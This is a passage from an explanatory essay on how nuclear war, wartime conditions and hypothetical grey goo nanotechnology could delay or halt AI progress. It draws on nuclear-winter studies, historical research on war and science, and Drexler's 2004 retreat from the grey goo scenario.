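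The kind of fire matters because a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, lifts smoke much higher than a fire that spreads along a front. Hiroshima had a firestorm. Robock and his colleagues objected in 2019 that the Los Alamos simulation could not have produced one. They made four main criticisms, and Reisner and colleagues, in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, answered each of them:

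- Too little fuel. The simulation used a suburb of Atlanta, which has less to burn than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. The Los Alamos team ran new simulations with a range of fuel loads. With far more fuel the fires gave off much more soot, but still only about 6% of it reached the stratosphere.
- Too much wind, which would stop separate fires from merging. The team replied that the wind at ground level was only 2.4 metres per second, low enough for a firestorm.
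- No latent heat, the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. This heat gives smoke an extra lift. The team agreed that the question needs more research.
- Too short a run. The simulated fires lasted 40 minutes. The team replied that most of the soot able to rise high enough does so early.

The Los Alamos team conceded that its fires were not a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in South Asian cities, where most buildings are concrete. This argument is reasonable for India and Pakistan but weaker for the United States, where most houses have wooden frames, though they also stand further apart. The missing latent heat is a more serious gap. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere and stayed there for months, so soot can rise as Robock's group describes. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 Tg of soot, and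 they are poor evidence about how a concrete city burns.

A third group, Wagman and colleagues, found a result between the two. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), they simulated individual smoke plumes for the same war and concluded that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. ZME Science reports that fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C in the simulations, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect.

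### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee did not decide between the groups. It ran no models of its own and did not say how much cooling any of its four scenarios would cause. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next and is greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about how people and economies would respond. Researchers have poor data on how much flammable material cities contain, and existing models often cannot predict how high smoke from an intense city fire would rise. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. Speakers at the report's launch also urged researchers to pay more attention to the range of possible outcomes and less to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies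 roll out study on enviro effects*.

The size of a US-Russian war is also very uncertain. In Xia's largest scenario, 4,400 warheads hit cities, more than twice as many warheads as in the largest scenario the committee proposed. At the same amount of soot per warhead, 2,000 warheads would produce about 70 Tg. That is probably too high, because many of them would hit missile silos and bases rather than cities. If only 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, only about 4 Tg would get there. That estimate is also uncertain, because the Los Alamos simulations covered only small weapons, and larger ones would start larger fires. Crop losses depend heavily on how much soot the fires send up. In Xia's results, 4 Tg would reduce world production of the main crops by less than a tenth, and 70 Tg by more than half.

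In 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented simulations that assumed 16 Tg from a US-Russian war, which is within this range and about a ninth of Xia's figure (Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*). Zhuo's team found that an Indian-Pakistani war with 5 Tg could damage the ozone layer as badly as the US-Russian war, because air currents in the tropics carry pollutants higher.

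In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly set up a 21-member scientific panel to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The last UN study of this kind dates from 1988. The Rutgers group has released its climate and crop results for other researchers to use, according to Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, which lists the group's publications.

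### Hunger, water and trade

A severe crop failure would deprive AI research of the people and institutions it needs. Researchers who couldn't buy food would stop working or leave, and a government that couldn't feed its population would be unlikely to let companies spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres. The shortage would last as long as the cooling, which is about a decade in Xia's simulations and closer to four years if Wagman's team is right.

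The United States could feed itself after a small war but not after a large one. If it gave half its animal feed to people and all food trade stopped, Americans would have about 70% more calories than in 2010 with 5 Tg of soot, a third fewer with 27 Tg, and almost 80% fewer with 47 Tg. China has less to spare and would lose 60% of its calories with 27 Tg. So a war in South Asia that produced that much soot could stop most AI research in both countries even if no warheads landed in either.

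Damage to the ozone layer could prolong the food shortage, because the extra ultraviolet light would harm crops and could keep harvests low after temperatures recover. Xia's crop model doesn't include this effect. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also estimates up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer in the century after a 5 Tg war, far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine.

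Cold would also threaten industry more directly. Jehn and colleagues cite a finding that frost reaching deeper into the ground in a nuclear winter could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude. That area includes South Korea, the Netherlands and nearly all of the United States, though most of Taiwan lies just south of it. Chip factories use large amounts of very pure water, so burst water mains could close factories the war had not damaged. Solar and wind power would also produce less electricity.

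Long-distance trade could fail even if most ports and ships survived. Governments would ban exports of food and fuel, insurers would refuse to cover ships, and banks might be unable to process payments. Nick Ritchie argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a "limited" exchange could set off such failures far from the fighting, because food, power and finance systems are closely linked. For AI, the main loss would be the supply of new chips, which would not recover until the countries involved could trade reliably again. That might take a year or two after a small war and decades after a large one.

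### A regional war and a full-scale war

Jehn and colleagues list the countries most likely to suffer nuclear attacks. The nine that have nuclear weapons come first, followed by countries in conflict with one of them. Members of NATO and other American allies, such as Japan, are also at higher risk. Comparing this list with a map of the AI industry gives an uncomfortable result:

| Input | Where most of it is | Why that place is at risk |
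|---|---|---|
| Leading AI laboratories | United States, Britain, China | Nuclear-armed |
| AI chips in use | United States (about 72%), China (about 10%) | Nuclear-armed |
| Making and packaging processors | Taiwan | In conflict with China |
| Fast memory | South Korea | American ally, in conflict with North Korea |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Member of NATO |

The power grids that supply the laboratories and most of the chips are in the same countries.

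An Indian-Pakistani war would not directly hit any of the places in the table. India would lose many software engineers and some data centres, but the chip supply chain and the leading laboratories would survive. If the Los Alamos team is right about the soot, the war would affect AI mainly through a financial shock and disrupted trade, and a reasonable guess is a delay of some months. If 5 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere, harvests would fall by more than they ever have since records began in 1961, and the delay might be one to three years. Such a war would be likely to halt progress for a decade or longer only if the soot reached about 27 Tg or more.

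Other regional wars could do more harm with fewer weapons. A few dozen warheads on South Korea could destroy most of the world's supply of fast memory, and the same number on Taiwan would destroy the fabs and kill the engineers who know how to rebuild them. The delay would then be at least as long as after the conventional invasion of Taiwan described earlier, roughly four years or more, and fear of further attacks could prolong it.

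A full-scale war between the United States and Russia would destroy much of American industry in a few days. If the United States and China both lost all their AI chips, the rest of the world would have about 18% of today's computing power, as much as the whole world had less than two years ago. Much of that is in Europe, Japan and other allied countries that the war might also hit. The surviving chips would be usable only where power was still reliable, and their number would shrink without new supplies. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years.

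Few countries outside the likely target areas could take over chipmaking. Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay do well in the review by Jehn and colleagues because they are far from the likely targets and produce plenty of food, but none of them makes advanced chips. Australia is also an American ally, which could make it a target. Singapore and Malaysia have factories for older kinds of chips, packaging plants and many data centres, but they import much of their food and nearly all their chipmaking equipment, so they could not keep the industry going alone for long.

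A nuclear war would delay AI least if it were fought between the US and Russia, spared East Asia and produced little soot. China would keep its laboratories, data centres and fabs, though its fabs make less advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea could go on producing if they could get food, fuel and spare parts. Advanced AI might then arrive five to fifteen years late. If the war also reached China, Taiwan and South Korea, no country would have both the factories and the specialists to make advanced chips, and a halt of several decades would be likely even without a nuclear winter. In Xia's 150 Tg scenario, which includes attacks on China and Japan, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. But *Extinction of the human species* concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, so the halt need not be permanent.

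## Does war slow technology down or speed it up?

Wars have sped some technologies up and held others back. The United States came out of the Second World War with the atomic bomb, radar and a lead in electronics, while some German universities had still not recovered from the Nazi period half a century later. Much of the difference depends on whether enemies attack the leading research country, whether that country can still get the inputs it needs, and whether the technology helps to win the war. By these criteria, an arms race without fighting would probably speed AI up. A war over Taiwan would probably delay advanced AI unless it was already within about a year of arriving, and a nuclear war that hit both the United States and East Asia would stop progress.

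### The case for acceleration

Governments at war pay for research that nobody would fund in peacetime, and they accept a lot of waste to get results quickly. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. Nobody knew which way of making the bomb's fuel would work, so the Manhattan Project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. It also borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind magnets, because copper was scarce.

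War also sped up early computing. British engineers built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to help break German ciphers, and the US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery firing tables. Few private customers would have paid for either machine. But Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so most other engineers could not learn from it.

These stories can't show how much the war sped up the technology, or whether the gains lasted. The best evidence on whether they lasted comes from *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), a study of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Before the war, the US government funded very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, nearly one in eight American patents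 came from government-funded research, more than five times the prewar share.

Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1941–1948 patents that the OSRD funded, and compared that share with the cluster's patenting from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, the clusters that later received the most money were growing no faster than the others. They surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then pulled steadily ahead. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

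Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, is an extreme case. Its communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell afterwards, but in 1965 they were still more than ten times the prewar level.

The growth did not come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions, and the result held after accounting for later government funding. New companies appeared and existing ones moved in, which suggests that a few years of spending started growth that then sustained itself.

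The study is more convincing about where invention happened than about how much there was in total. Patenting fell in the clusters that received little money, so some inventors or projects may have moved. Gross and Sampat also found that in the most heavily funded technologies, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France. Their method allows for a general decline in European patenting, so bombing and occupation could explain the gap only if they hurt those fields more than others. But American companies may have won some of this work from European competitors.

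The results are also about research money rather than war. Governments could spend as much in peacetime, although it has usually taken a war or the threat of one to persuade them.

### The case for damage

The First World War damaged science even in countries where little fighting took place. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how the war cut scientists off from each other. The Allies and the Central Powers stopped exchanging research in 1914, and Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

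The First World War badly disrupted communication between scientists. Stamps in the Harvard library show that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

The researchers combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 journals. The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, compared with citations to work from home. Scientists cited the enemy's prewar papers as much as before, so the drop most likely came from not seeing the new papers rather than from refusing to cite them.

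To test whether this affected research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on the enemy's best work with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists relied more on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to the other camp's best work also produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents. The result held when the team left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons. Like the OSRD study, this one compares groups, so it doesn't measure how much the war reduced science overall.

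Losing scientists altogether does more lasting harm. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how German science was affected by the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwanted scientists and by the Allied bombing of university buildings. Neither had much to do with how well a department's research was going, so their effects are easier to separate from other causes.

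| Loss to a department | Fall in output at first | Did the fall last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of its buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing scientists did four times as much damage to output as losing the same share of buildings. Dismissing star scientists did the most damage, because they attracted other good scientists.

Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States and Britain, and some of them worked on the atomic bomb. The world as a whole therefore lost less than Germany did. The world would not recover part of the loss this way if a war killed the scientists.

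More recently, the war in Ukraine has set back general science while speeding up a technology that soldiers needed. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reports that the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2022, which probably understates the damage because papers take a long time to appear. The war had damaged 22 of the country's top 100 universities, but the paper attributes most of the decline to the loss of people and of international cooperation. Meanwhile, Ukrainian companies became some of the world's leading makers of combat drones.

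### What separates the cases

American laboratories did well in the Second World War partly because no enemy could reach them. In Berlin, the engineer Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in 1941, two years before Colossus, but Allied bombs destroyed it in 1943. The American biochemists, however, lost a large part of the research they depended on even though they too were safe from attack, thousands of kilometres from the front.

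An intact country can sometimes replace an input it loses. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The US government paid for a synthetic rubber industry that met most of the country's needs by 1944. This is probably the most hopeful precedent for a country that loses its supply of chips. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and American firms could build the plants themselves. Making advanced chips requires ASML's machines, and new fabs take years to build.

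Wartime governments also neglect technologies that won't help them win, or won't help soon enough. OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it regarded rockets as weapons for a later war. American factories stopped making television sets for the public from 1942 to 1945. German officials declined to fund a faster, electronic version of Zuse's computer, partly because they expected the war to be over before he could finish it.

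All of this evidence comes from wars that were fairly favourable to research. Both world wars left US factories, universities and the patent office undamaged, and most of the measured gains are American. No war has ruined every industrial power, so nobody can do a similar study of one. The historical record therefore provides a lot of evidence about wars in which research can continue somewhere safe, but almost none about a full-scale nuclear war.

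### Would governments at war support AI?

The American military clearly thinks that AI will help it win. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), ordered it to become an "AI-first" force. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that his memorandum set up seven urgent projects and a 30-day requirement for keeping the military's models up to date. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy* adds that the department plans to invest heavily in computing power and may build data centres on its bases.

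Hegseth's language also recalls the urgency of the 1940s. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" and listed testing and evaluation among the barriers to remove. All this came before the war with Iran began in February. In June President Trump told all national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. By July the Pentagon's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

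Most of these orders are about using existing AI models, though, rather than paying to develop better ones. More military customers bring AI companies some extra revenue, but the Pentagon is not yet funding AI research the way OSRD funded radar research.

The Iran war seems to have made it harder for the military to buy AI. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that commands buy most of their AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the war drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, none of it specifically for AI software. Lackey works for a company that sells such software and has an open interest in more funding, but the budget figures are public. A short, unplanned war can crowd out new technology, at least until Congress provides more money.

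Government support might also not go to the strongest companies. In September, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

War would probably speed up AI less than it sped up technology in the 1940s, mainly because AI already has money on a wartime scale. OSRD's contracts for the whole war cost about as much, in today's money, as Anthropic spent on computing in three months of 2026. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion at the time, or over $30 billion today, less than the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute this year. Radar and nuclear physics had been short of money before the war, so public funding made an enormous difference to them. AI companies are mostly short of chips, and spending more doesn't produce many more chips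 in the first year or two.

State money would matter more if a war frightened off private investors. The US government could afford to replace their funding, since $50 billion is about a twentieth of its annual defence budget. OSRD's history suggests that the government could set up the arrangements within a year or so.

### What a government could gain by redirecting chips

A government can't quickly make more chips, but it can change how companies use the ones they have. Suppose AI companies use half of their computing power for research and half to serve customers. If a government at war moved all of it to research, research computing power would double immediately. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, that doubling would take about nine months in peacetime (ln 2 / ln 2.6 ≈ 0.73 years), so the government would make a one-time gain of about nine months.

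In a war over Taiwan, this gain would compete with the loss of new chips. Take the research computing power available before the war as 1, and assume, as in the earlier calculation, that deliveries during the war add only a fifth of the original stock each year. After *t* years, researchers would have:

- in peace: 2.6^t
- in war: 2 × (1 + 0.2t)

Researchers would have more computing power than in peacetime for about the first 0.9 years, and less after that. After two years they would have 2.8 instead of 6.8, which would put them about 0.9 years behind schedule. Without the redirection, they would be about 1.6 years behind.

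So a war over Taiwan could bring advanced AI forward if it was already very close when the war began. This possibility matters because Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. However, the calculation favours acceleration because it leaves out any chips that the armed forces requisition and the loss of customers who now pay for much of the companies' work. It also assumes a particular split of computing power between research and customers. If companies already use three quarters of their computing power for research, redirecting the rest would gain them about four months instead of nine.

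A war with China could also drive some of the best researchers out of American laboratories. Many AI researchers in the United States were born in China, and a frightened government might dismiss or deport them. In 1950, for example, American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. If Waldinger's findings apply to AI, expelling leading researchers would do more lasting harm than losing some buildings. It might still do less harm than losing the chips, because AI research depends on equipment much more than most science did in the 1930s.

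Losing contact with Chinese laboratories would probably matter less to American AI companies than the break of 1914 did to American biochemists. The leading American companies are ahead of their Chinese competitors and already keep many of their methods secret from each other. Chinese companies would lose more because they have more to learn from American work.

### Which wars would speed AI up?

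AI is similarly useful to the military in every war between major powers, so a war's effect on AI progress depends mostly on whether the laboratories and the chip supply survive.

| Conflict | Are the leading laboratories safe? | Do new chips keep arriving? | Probable effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race without fighting | Yes | Yes | Faster |
| Distant war, such as the one with Iran | Yes | Mostly | Little change |
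| Conventional war over Taiwan | Mostly, in the United States | No | Perhaps faster for about a year, then slower |
| Nuclear war that hits the United States and East Asia | No | No | Halt |

An arms race offers most of war's benefits to technology without the destruction. According to Gross and Sampat, the share of American patents funded by the US government at the height of the Cold War was still a little over half its wartime peak. If China and the United States believed that advanced AI would decide the balance of power, both would have a strong reason to pay for more chip factories and power plants, and several years to build them. Both might also skip safety tests that slowed them down.

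A distant war mainly affects AI through energy prices, investors' confidence and damage to particular sites, such as the Amazon data centres struck this year. It could speed AI up if it led governments to spend more on research, but the Iran war has not yet had that effect.

In a war over Taiwan, the length of the interruption to chip supply would matter more than the government's urgency. A government can redirect its existing chips to research only once, while the loss from missing deliveries grows every year. If the island's fabs stayed closed for five years, the field would end up more than three years behind, even if research computing power doubled at the start.

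If a nuclear war destroyed American and East Asian industry, wartime urgency would hardly matter, because the surviving governments would have few chips or specialists.

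## What is grey goo, and why did its author step back from it?

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced grey goo, the runaway spread of tiny self-copying machines, in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He meant it as a worst case to weigh against the benefits of nanotechnology. By 2004 he considered the scenario a distraction, because he had concluded that manufacturing would not require self-copying machines that could survive on their own. But he never said such machines were impossible, and he still worried about what people might build on purpose.

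### From self-copying machines to grey goo

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. The machine needs a complete description of itself to work from, and the new machine needs that description too. But a description cannot contain a full copy of itself, just as a box cannot contain another box of the same size. Von Neumann solved this by using the description twice. One part of his machine reads the description and builds what it describes. Another part copies the description without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Living cells do much the same with DNA, as biologists discovered after von Neumann had designed his machine.

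Von Neumann's machine was a pattern on a grid of squares rather than a physical device. Nobody published a complete working version until 1995, and that version needs about 63 billion steps to copy itself. Von Neumann proved that self-copying is logically possible, but he did not show whether anyone could build such a machine out of atoms.

Drexler proposed an assembler, a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long that would pick up molecules from a conveyor and bond them to an unfinished structure. A tape made of a bumpy molecule would control the arm. According to his figures, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, each assembler would contain about a million atoms and put a million in place every second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules.

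An assembler cannot copy itself without help. A replicator would also need several more arms, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a small computer. Drexler estimated that all this would take fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as fast as some bacteria reproduce.

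Drexler imagined this replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, where it would be fairly harmless because it would stop when the chemicals ran out. Grey goo requires a much more capable machine that can survive outdoors, break down whatever it finds and get energy and building material from it. Drexler feared that such machines could outcompete living things. Artificial "plants" with leaves as efficient as solar cells might crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

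Drexler used the name "grey goo" to make the point that replicators could beat living things at reproducing and still be worth less than a single species of weed. The name has little to do with colour or texture. Freitas and Merkle prefer the term "global ecophagy", which means eating the world's environment.

### How the accident would unfold

The accident has four stages:

1. Somebody builds a replicator that can live outdoors, and it gets out. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* mentions both accident and "malevolent design" as possible causes.
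2. The replicator finds fuel. Plants, animals and soil contain plenty of carbon and chemical energy, so it could start almost anywhere that things grow.
3. It copies itself, and each copy can do everything the original could.
4. The copies outgrow the response. By the time there are enough of them to notice, they are multiplying faster than people can destroy them.

The last stage depends on doubling. If every replicator makes one copy of itself every 1,000 seconds, the total doubles in that time. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which would turn one replicator into about 69 billion (2^36). If only the first replicator made copies, it would make 36 in the same ten hours.

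Suppose each machine weighs 10^-15 kilograms, about as much as a bacterium. This figure is an assumption for the example. The number of doublings needed to reach a total mass *M* is then:

doublings = log₂(*M* / 10^-15 kg)

| Time since release | Doublings | Total mass of replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 0.07 grams |
| 17 hours | 60 | About a tonne |
| 27 hours | 99 | More than all the carbon in living things (about 550 billion tonnes) |
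| 37 hours | 132 | About the mass of the Earth |

The calculation unrealistically assumes unlimited fuel and no limit on how much heat the machines can give off. Drexler himself noted that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before the machines outweighed the Earth.

The exact weight of a replicator hardly matters. A billion carbon atoms weigh about a fiftieth as much as the machine in the example, so Drexler's own replicator would need only six more doublings, or about an hour and a half, to reach the same mass.

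The table also shows why a response could easily fail. After ten hours the replicators would together weigh less than a tenth of a gram, and probably nobody would notice them. If people discovered them when they weighed a tonne, about 11 hours would remain before they outweighed the carbon in all living things. Destroying 99.9% of them would gain less than three hours, because the survivors would make up the loss in ten doublings.

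The time per copy matters far more. If each machine copied itself once a day, 99 doublings would take more than three months, and at once a week they would take almost two years. People would then have some chance to study the machines, clear firebreaks around them and look for a way to destroy them.

Replicators would also have to travel. Those in the middle of a growing mass would soon use up everything within reach, so only those at the edge could keep copying themselves unless wind, water or people carried some elsewhere. Wind takes roughly two weeks to carry fine dust around the world at middle latitudes, and air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres. Drexler's "matter of days" therefore seems too short for the whole planet, even if the machines could copy themselves as fast as he supposed.

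### What it would do to AI research

At full scale, grey goo would permanently halt progress even if it left every data centre intact, because anyone who escaped the machines would starve once their stored food ran out. A few people in sealed shelters might last for years, but they could not make chips, and the biosphere they would need for food would be gone.

The replicators might destroy only one region if an ocean held them back, if they worked only in a warm climate, or if people found a way to stop them in time. The effect on AI would then depend on the region. Losing one with little AI industry would affect the field mainly through the shock to trade and investment. Losing Taiwan would delay AI for at least as long as an invasion of the island would, roughly four years or more. Losing the United States would eliminate most of the world's AI computing power and many of the leading laboratories.

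Rebuilding might be harder than after a war. Replicators that ate only carbon compounds would leave silicon chips and steel frames mostly intact, but they might eat the plastic in circuit boards and cable insulation. Nobody could safely go back for the surviving equipment until the replicators were gone. Other countries would probably refuse ships and aircraft from anywhere near the region, because one overlooked replicator could start the process again. That quarantine could interrupt the chip trade well beyond the area the replicators had destroyed.

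### The public debate of 2000 to 2004

*Engines of Creation* discussed grey goo in only two paragraphs and a note. The magazine *Omni* brought the idea to a wider readership in November 1986. It became a political issue only after Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. According to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

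Joy's main argument was that a small group might one day be able to make something that copies itself, so that a single mistake would multiply. Building an atomic bomb, by contrast, takes rare materials and a large government programme. Joy thought that grey goo could result from a simple laboratory accident, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had tunnel vision, projecting the technology forward while ignoring how societies would respond to it. This is a reasonable criticism of most technology forecasts, though it has less force against an accident that would be over in days.

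Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) gave the public a more vivid picture. University of Toronto Magazine describes its villains as swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve and "infect" people. Drexler's replicators could destroy the living world just by feeding and multiplying, without evolving, cooperating or hunting anyone.

British newspapers took up the grey goo argument in 2003, after Prince Charles raised questions about nanotechnology. A scientist writing in Physics World recalled banner headlines about robots turning the planet into grey goo. The prince later wrote that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the scenario. The astronomer Martin Rees took the scenario more seriously. According to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*, Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* that such robots would break no known physical law.

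The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Many experts at a workshop for the study thought that self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), concluded more cautiously that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. It gave much more attention to the possible health effects of nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products.

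A regulator in 2004 would have set the same policy whether grey goo was impossible or just too far off to matter. But only impossibility would rule out grey goo ever halting progress toward AI. Rees's point doesn't settle whether it could, because many machines that break no physical law are still too difficult for anyone to build.

### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler gave his own answer in June 2004, seven weeks before the British report, in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology* written with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Exponential manufacturing means using production equipment to make more production equipment, so that capacity can double repeatedly. In 1986 Drexler had expected replicators to do this, but he and Phoenix now argued that factories could do it better.

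Their factory would fit on a desktop and contain enormous numbers of nanoscale machines, each fixed in place and doing one job. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded and which promotes nanotechnology, explains in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) that the smallest machines would make tiny blocks and others would join these into larger and larger parts, an arrangement Ralph Merkle had developed. The factory could make the parts for a second factory, so capacity could still double. But no machine inside it could copy itself or work outside the factory, and the factory would depend on its owner for power and prepared chemicals.

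This design lacks nearly everything the accident requires. According to the paper's abstract, such a system would not need to move around or use natural resources, so it could not gather material or spread even if someone dumped it in a forest. It also could not mutate step by step, so it could not gradually evolve into something wild, as the robots do in Crichton's novel.

Phoenix and Drexler also made an argument about incentives. A free-living replicator would have to carry its own instructions, digest whatever it came across and withstand the weather, all inside a machine the size of a bacterium. It would be very difficult to design and worse at manufacturing than a factory, so a manufacturer would have no reason to build one. Runaway replication could happen only if somebody deliberately did the extra work. Phoenix and Drexler recommended prohibiting anything that resembled a dangerous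 replicator.

The argument is convincing for manufacturing but weaker for outdoor jobs that cover a large area. Someone who wanted to clean up an oil spill or wipe out a pest might see an advantage in a machine that spreads by itself. People have released living things for such reasons before, sometimes with bad results. In 1935, Australian officials introduced cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar cane fields, and the toads have been spreading across the country ever since. A prohibition would help only if governments could enforce it.

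Desktop factories would be safe in themselves, but they might make a dangerous replicator easier to build, since they would give many more people tools for placing molecules precisely. The abstract says that advanced nanotechnology could produce such replicators, though "with great difficulty and little incentive".

### What Drexler withdrew and what he kept

Drexler gave his reasons in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), an article in a British higher-education newspaper. He wrote that he had described the worst case in 1986 because he feared people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the dangers. Instead, the public came to picture nanotechnology as swarms of "nanobugs". Scientists in related fields tried to distance themselves from that picture, and some wrongly denied that molecular manufacturing was possible.

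He withdrew the claim that grey goo was a likely by-product of molecular manufacturing and called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He still considered it possible, and the same article states that runaway replication "is not forbidden by physical law". He also still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the technology's benefits without its risks. His main regrets were the catchy name and waiting too long to describe the desktop factory, which he pictured as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

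Drexler had a reason to calm people down, because he believed the scare had held back research in his field. But he had changed his mind about the technology long before the scare. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) already described factories rather than free-living replicators. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, also put less emphasis on accidents. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of that book, describes accidents as a problem that "seems manageable" and deliberate abuse as a far greater one.

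By 2004 Drexler's main concern was deliberate abuse. He and Phoenix expected non-replicating weapons to be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract money, so they saw the danger mostly as a matter of military competition and arms control. On this view, nanotechnology is more likely to interrupt AI progress by making a war worse than by causing a grey goo accident.

Six years later, Chalmers listed grey goo among possible disasters, but he wrote only that he could not exclude it. That is consistent with what Phoenix and Drexler said. Their argument implies that the accident is much less likely, because somebody would first have to decide to build a machine that manufacturers don't need.

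An accident could still follow from that decision. In 1979 anthrax that the Soviet Union had deliberately produced escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The outbreak ended by itself because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but a replicator that escaped from a weapons laboratory would keep copying itself for as long as it could find fuel.

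## Could runaway nanomachines be built, and could they come before advanced AI?

Nobody knows how to build a machine that could start grey goo, and current research is nowhere near doing so. No known law of physics rules out such a machine, but waste heat would slow the goo's spread, and a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would be extremely hard to design. Advanced AI will very probably come first, unless something else holds AI back for decades. Mirror-image bacteria are a more realistic hazard of a similar kind, and scientists might be able to make them within 10 to 30 years.

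### What would slow grey goo down?

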